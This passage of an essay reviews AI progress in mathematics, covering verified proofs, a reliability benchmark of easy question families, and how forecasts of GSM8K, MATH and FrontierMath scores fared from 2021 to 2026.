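- **The Navier–Stokes problem.** This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems and concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI used AI to make progress on it, with formal verification of the work.
- **The generalized Riemann hypothesis.** This extends a conjecture of 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Kelly and colleagues cite a report by Levent Alpöge of a formalization in Lean.

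If each line of a Lean proof had an independent 1% chance of being wrong and nobody corrected the errors, a 1,000-line proof would almost never pass the computer's check. Models can produce long valid proofs because they and the systems around them can discard failed attempts and repair broken steps. A model can't do either when it writes out a 100-digit sum in one reply. People find the sum easier, but for a language model the number of unchecked steps can matter more than the difficulty of the ideas.

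Pattern matching alone might still explain some of this success. Howlett reports that the systems in the June test were especially good at finding obscure results and trying familiar techniques in new settings. In one case, a system followed a strategy that the people who posed the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. Even so, the models have solved research problems and contributed to formally verified progress on Navier–Stokes, so either they do more than match patterns or pattern matching can achieve much more than the critics thought.

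Marcus warned against trusting the unaided output of language models. Mathematicians can rely on these proofs because a separate program checked them, so the proofs don't show that a language model can be trusted on its own.

### Easy questions, sixteen times over

The critics' argument still holds only for reliability. *Humanity's First Exam*, built by Kelly and colleagues at Google and published in November 2026, measures how consistently models handle elementary tasks. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with four closely related versions of a task. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

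Each of the 18 models tested had four tries at every question. The strictest score counts a family of questions only if all 16 answers are right.

| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved when one success in four tries is enough | 100% |
| Families with every answer right | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the 18 models on the strictest measure. The weakest model's scores on the second and third measures differed by 80 points.

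If a model got each answer right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only 61% of the families without a mistake (0.97¹⁶). The top five models did much better, so their errors must cluster in particular families. They got some tasks right nearly every time but remained unreliable on others that they could sometimes do.

The scores overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues picked questions that had already caused failures. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be simple to explain and easy for people to solve, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. In about one in 13 of these families, the best model got at least one of its 16 answers wrong. This doesn't support Rojas's conclusion that the model gets roughly one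 in 13 easy questions wrong.

The exam is also a weak test of arithmetic. Only 12 of its 544 questions test basic calculation, and 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception tasks. Longer reasoning helped much less with these tasks than with text and symbols. We can infer little about whether a model has learned a general method for multiplication from its failure to count mugs in a picture.

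The top models could solve every family when one success was enough, so their remaining failures look more like abilities used inconsistently than missing abilities. That inconsistency is a weakness for someone who needs a correct answer every time. Marcus would probably say that a system that truly understood a task would never fail at it, a standard that people don't meet either. But people usually know which tasks are easy for them. A user can't tell from a model's success on hard mathematics which simple questions it will get wrong.

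## Which forecasts came true, and which failed?

Arguments like Marcus's are hard to judge because they include no number or date. But from 2021, researchers and forecasters also published exact figures, such as the score models would reach by a certain day or how large a model would need to be to reach a certain score. Most of these forecasts concerned harder mathematics than GSM8K, so they also show how much people could have learned from school arithmetic about what came next.

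### How large a model would it take?

In 2021, larger models did better on most tests, so people asked how large a model would have to be to pass a hard one. The usual answer assumed that the score rises by a fixed number of points each time the number of parameters, *N*, grows tenfold:

score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *N*.

This is a log-linear trend. Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the models they have, then solve for the *N* that gives the score they want.

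Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the full GSM8K training set. From the results, they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 model, to solve 80% of the test problems. Their 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6%, so the estimate implies a gain of roughly 9.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in size.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, made a similar estimate for competition problems. They had trained four versions of GPT-2:

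| Parameters | MATH score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 5.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 6.2% |
| 0.7 billion | 6.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% |

A 15-fold increase in size added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 26 tenfold increases, which leads to the paper's figure of 10³⁵ parameters. (A student who didn't like mathematics scored 40% on a sample of 20 problems. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, and missed the other two only through slips in arithmetic.)

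An estimate extrapolated so far beyond its data is extremely sensitive to small changes in that data. If the largest GPT-2 had solved 25 more of the 5,000 test problems, the same calculation would have given about 10²⁸ parameters, millions of times fewer.

Minerva passed 40% on MATH in June 2022, 15 months after the MATH paper appeared. Its 62-billion-parameter version scored 43.4% with a majority vote, so the paper's estimate of the parameters needed was too high by a factor of about 10²⁴. Models passed 80% on GSM8K by the end of 2022. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) cites 2022 work by Huang and colleagues, who raised PaLM's score from 74% to 82% by fine-tuning it on model-generated solutions. PaLM is about 18,500 times smaller than the estimate for GSM8K. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reached 81.5% with a generator and a verifier of 1.3 billion parameters each.

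### How a condition got lost

Strictly speaking, neither estimate has turned out to be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated what fine-tuning alone would require in order to argue for using verifiers instead. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that increasing budgets and model sizes would be impractical if the trend continued, and that large gains would need new algorithms. Nobody has built a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, let alone 10³⁵, and the later gains came from the kind of change both groups had called for.

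Many people nevertheless inferred from the estimates that progress would be slow. A 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence quotes Hendrycks and colleagues' statement about algorithms and comments that they "seemed to imply it would take a while" for scores to become really good. One forum commenter predicted that no model would pass 90% on MATH by 2030 because doing so would require significant algorithmic improvements, but models passed 90% by the end of 2024.

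"Larger models won't be enough" implies "this will take a long time" only if better methods are slow to arrive. It was reasonable to assume in early 2021 that they would be, because Hendrycks and colleagues had tried having their models write out a solution before answering, and it lowered accuracy. Anyone who read the paper would have concluded that this method had already failed on MATH, though it later worked very well on GSM8K.

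The same paper also contained evidence suggesting that better training text could make up for a smaller model. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their GPT-2 models on 23 gigabytes of mathematical exercises, from simple addition to university calculus, before fine-tuning them. The smallest GPT-2 then did about as well as a fine-tuned GPT-3 model 130 times its size without this training. The trend line measured only the effect of size, so it did not account for gains from better training text.

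Another estimate by Cobbe and colleagues has held up better. They thought GPT-3 would probably need at least 100 times more training problems to reach 80% by fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues trained a small generator on about 1,600 times as many problems as GSM8K provides, and it scored only 68.2% without its verifier.

### The contest of 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the MATH paper, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters had to predict the best scores on MATH and three other tests as of 30 June in each of the next four years, giving a range of probabilities as well as a single figure.

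The forecasters predicted MATH scores of 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. According to Planned Obsolescence, these predictions were bolder than Steinhardt's own expectations, and the forecasters thought a score above 20% in 2022 was extremely unlikely. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%.

Google announced Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. If it had waited one more day, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too optimistic. The record had not changed for more than a year before it rose by 43 points, so the accuracy of a forecast for one particular date depended heavily on luck. The range of probabilities the forecasters gave is a fairer test, and they failed that too, because they had assigned almost no probability to a jump of this size.

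Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which explains part of the failure. But Steinhardt had also paid a separate group of experienced forecasters, who had no such limit, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50% even by 2026.

The forecasters had very little evidence of what the best models of 2021 could have done. The 6.9% came from a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and nobody had given a large model the same mathematical training. The history of other benchmarks would have been a better guide. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced the test.

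The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. They predicted 57%, and the result was about 68%. But they overestimated progress at recognising images altered to fool a model.

### Did GSM8K give any warning?

The contest closed at the end of September 2021, and OpenAI published GSM8K in October. The forecasters therefore couldn't have used it, but anyone who followed the subject over the next few months could have watched its scores climb:

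| Date | New method | GSM8K score | Best published MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Verifier | 55% | 6.9% |
| January 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting | 56.9% (PaLM) | 6.9% |
| March 2022 | Majority vote | 74.4% (PaLM) | 6.9% |
| June 2022 | Minerva | 78.5% | 50.3% |

The dates are those of the methods. Google didn't publish PaLM until April, so its scores came out slightly later than the table suggests.

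In hindsight, GSM8K looks like a very good leading indicator, since its scores rose first and MATH scores followed three to eight months later. The sizes of the gains also look similar when measured in log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of problems solved. Log-odds make it easier to compare differences between scores near 0% and scores near 50%. Having PaLM write out its steps and taking a vote among its answers raised its GSM8K score from 17.9% to 74.4%, a rise of 2.6 in log-odds. Adding 2.6 to the log-odds of the earlier MATH score of 6.9% gives a score of 50%, almost exactly what Minerva achieved on MATH.

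The match is a coincidence, because the gains on the two tests had different causes. Writing out steps had tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K but got it to only 8.8% on MATH. About 60% of Minerva's improvement over PaLM came from its mathematical training text, which that winter's GSM8K results gave no reason to expect. Voting, however, helped about equally on both tests, adding 17 points on MATH and 18 on GSM8K.

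An attentive reader in April 2022 could have worked out that the MATH record of 6.9% was badly out of date, since nobody had published a result using the new methods, and that voting would probably help once a model solved a fair share of the problems. Together, these points made a score above 20% quite likely within a year or so. A reader who had also noticed the effect of the exercises in the MATH paper might have forecast a higher score, but nobody could have derived 50% by June from the published results.

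Few people seem to have gone even that far. In mid-2022, a research group led by Karger ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events in general) made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. Steinhardt reports that in the first stage, the superforecasters gave about a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. All the GSM8K results in the table above except Minerva's were already public at that stage. Some superforecasters may have run out of time, and the experts, who gave much higher figures, may already have heard of Minerva.

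### How Steinhardt made his forecast

In July 2022, less than three weeks after the contest's first result, Steinhardt published his own prediction for June 2023 and the reasoning behind it. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, describes an hour's exercise with his research group, who approached the question from several directions:

| Line of reasoning | Best MATH score in June 2023 |
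|---|---|
| Progress continues at 2.9 points a month | 85% |
| Progress slows to 60% of that rate, as it tends to after a first big gain | 71% |
| Researchers make the obvious improvements to Minerva | 71%, probably between 64% and 78% |
| Nobody makes significant progress (a 12% chance) | 50% to 55% |

Steinhardt settled on a median of 71%, meaning he thought the result was equally likely to be above or below it. He then raised this to 73% because Metaculus, a site that combines many volunteers' predictions, had a median of 74%.

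Steinhardt based his third line of reasoning partly on GSM8K. Written steps had added about 40 points on GSM8K but only 5 to 25 on other tasks, so he suspected it was an easy case. On GSM8K, a calculator had added 4 points to PaLM's score, and a verifier had added 20 to GPT-3's. He thought there was an even chance that someone would try a calculator on MATH if at least one industry laboratory published a paper on mathematics. He was more doubtful about verifiers. He expected an effective one to be hard to build because MATH problems are more varied than those in GSM8K, and he wasn't sure anyone would seriously try within the year.

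He also looked at Minerva's mistakes. About 30% seemed to be calculation errors, which he considered fairly easy to fix. When the 62-billion-parameter version wrote 256 solutions to each problem, at least one solution was correct, with correct reasoning, for at least 68% of the problems. A majority vote gave the right answer for only 43%, so a better way of choosing among the solutions could add up to 25 points without improving the model.

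### The results for 2023

The best eligible score in June 2023 was 69.6%, from Lightman and colleagues' work with a model built from GPT-4. These were the forecasts from July 2022:

| Forecaster | MATH (median) | MMLU (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | about 82% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| **Result** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus first, slightly ahead of himself, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. Hypermind did well on MATH, where its narrow range included the result, but it came last because its MMLU forecast was far too low for the second year running. The rankings of the two tournament groups are provisional because the organisers had asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023.

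A forecast can be right by accident, so Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his. The table compares the improvement he expected from each source with his later estimate of what that source contributed, in percentage points.

| Source of improvement | Expected in 2022 | Estimated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better method than majority vote | 8, perhaps up to 25 | 0 (about 10, but ineligible) |
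| Better use of written steps | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| More mathematical fine-tuning | about 5 | −1 |
| A better balance of model size and training text | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More training text for the larger model | not considered | 2 |

The estimates for 2023 add up to 18 points, close to the actual gain of 19.3, but they are informed guesses because OpenAI had published very little about how it trained GPT-4. In effect, Steinhardt had a good list of possible causes but was less sure which would occur.

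The 10 points that didn't count came from the verifier Steinhardt had doubted. Lightman and colleagues' verifier reached 78.2% on MATH within the year, but the contest's rules excluded the result because of the data they had trained on. If it had counted, Steinhardt's median forecast would have been five points too low instead of three points too high.

The gain from verifiers on GSM8K predicted the gain on MATH better than Steinhardt had assumed. The 20-point gain he quoted was measured against a single attempt, but Minerva already used majority voting. In late 2022, Uesato and colleagues made the fairer comparison on GSM8K and found that a verifier trained on solution steps scored 8 points higher than majority voting. The corresponding gain on MATH was 9 points.

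Readers of *AI Forecasting Two Years In* also argued about whether models should be allowed tools. By August 2023, GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH using a tool that runs code. One reader thought this should count. Another replied that the questions had always assumed no calculator, because a short script can try a thousand possibilities to find the right one, and the test then measures the ability to write a script. Comparing forecasts with results therefore requires knowing whether the forecaster meant scores with or without tools.

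### The end of 2024

In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus forecasters to predict the best score by the end of 2024. The best score was 94.8%, and the community's last forecast was 95%. This is weak evidence of foresight because people could revise their forecasts until the question closed, so older predictions are more informative. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters expected 52% by the middle of 2025. In July 2022, after Minerva, Metaculus expected 83% in June 2024 and 88% a year later, which was still too low but much closer.

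The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that, in the tournament's forecasts for 2024, AI experts had given a 21.4% probability to the MATH result that occurred, and superforecasters 9.3%. Both groups had thought it even less likely that AI systems would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The experts had given that an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

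The same people were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate new technology in general. An analysis of Metaculus that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023 similarly found that forecasters had underestimated scores on AI benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers.

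Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities. Mathematics scores fit neither description, and no simple trend would have worked for MATH. In 2021 there was only one record, so there was no trend to extend. A year later, a straight-line extension gave 85%, about 15 points too high.

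### FrontierMath

As scores on MATH approached their ceiling, forecasters moved on to FrontierMath, a set of several hundred problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The problems typically take an expert hours or days to solve, but each has an answer that a program can check. The best score in late 2024 was 2% until OpenAI announced that its o3 model had reached 24%.

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people around that time to predict the score at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. The median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Epoch AI notes that many participants were early in their AI careers and expected rapid progress, so they weren't typical of experts or the public.

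That median was accurate largely because of o3. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that by the end of 2024, a year early, results had already passed the median forecast of people who answered before o3 was announced. People who answered afterwards gave considerably higher figures. They had seen what o1's training method could do in o3, and only had to judge how much more progress it would bring in another 12 months.

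Forecasts did much worse the next year. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews forecasts that he and others made for a panel in 2025. Todd, a writer on AI who was more optimistic about progress than most of the panel, predicted in August 2025 that the score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score reached 40% within four months and 94% by September 2026.

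Todd gives two reasons for the error. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one. He had also been thinking in percentage points. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a score that has been rising slowly near zero can suddenly seem to jump.

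Even on a better scale, the forecast depends on where the trend begins. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 had measured the past year's progress in log-odds and assumed another year like it. The forecast for the end of 2026 would be 96% if the trend started from the 2% before o3, but 60% if it started from o3's 24%. The two starting points are only weeks apart, and choosing between them means deciding whether a jump like o3's is a normal part of progress or a single event.

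### Wrong trend, wrong method or wrong meaning

Todd's forecast for 2026 was wrong mostly because he underestimated how quickly existing methods would produce progress. He had chosen the right test and expected those methods to keep working. Such errors shrink as results accumulate, and Todd reports that his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

The misses of 2021 and 2022 came from how the forecasts were made, and more data of the same kind would not have helped. Adding a fifth and sixth GPT-2 model would have made the trend line for MATH more precise but no closer to Minerva's score. Finnveden's extrapolation from GPT-3 to PaLM held up better, partly because he averaged many tests and partly because PaLM was tested on most of them in much the same way as GPT-3. Forecasters who can't name the next technique can still allow for one, as Steinhardt was doing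 by July 2022 with an 80% range of 55% to 90%.

School arithmetic results were most useful for predicting which methods would work, because researchers tended to try new ideas on school arithmetic first. For voting and verifiers, the results also indicated roughly how much the methods would add. They did not predict the gain from mathematical training text, which accounted for most of the jump in 2022.

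A forecaster can also predict a score correctly but misjudge what it means. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet against a list of milestones with people who thought AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. One milestone was a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, well before the bet's first date, 2026.

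After Minerva, one person who had bet against rapid progress decided that MATH had been surprisingly easy, not that language models had become surprisingly good at mathematics. This was partly right, because the early record came from such a small model. But it was a poor guide to the future, since anyone who dismissed the score this way would have had no reason to expect an olympiad gold medal three years later.

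The largest error in judging what benchmark scores meant concerned research. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so quickly, and he had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

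Scores can mislead in the same direction outside mathematics. The 421 people in the AI Digest's survey predicted most of the benchmark scores closely, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, when the companies were actually earning $30.4 billion. Skill at predicting scores also didn't settle what people should expect from AI. Epoch AI found that participants who thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who thought it would take longer. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on its short-term questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction.
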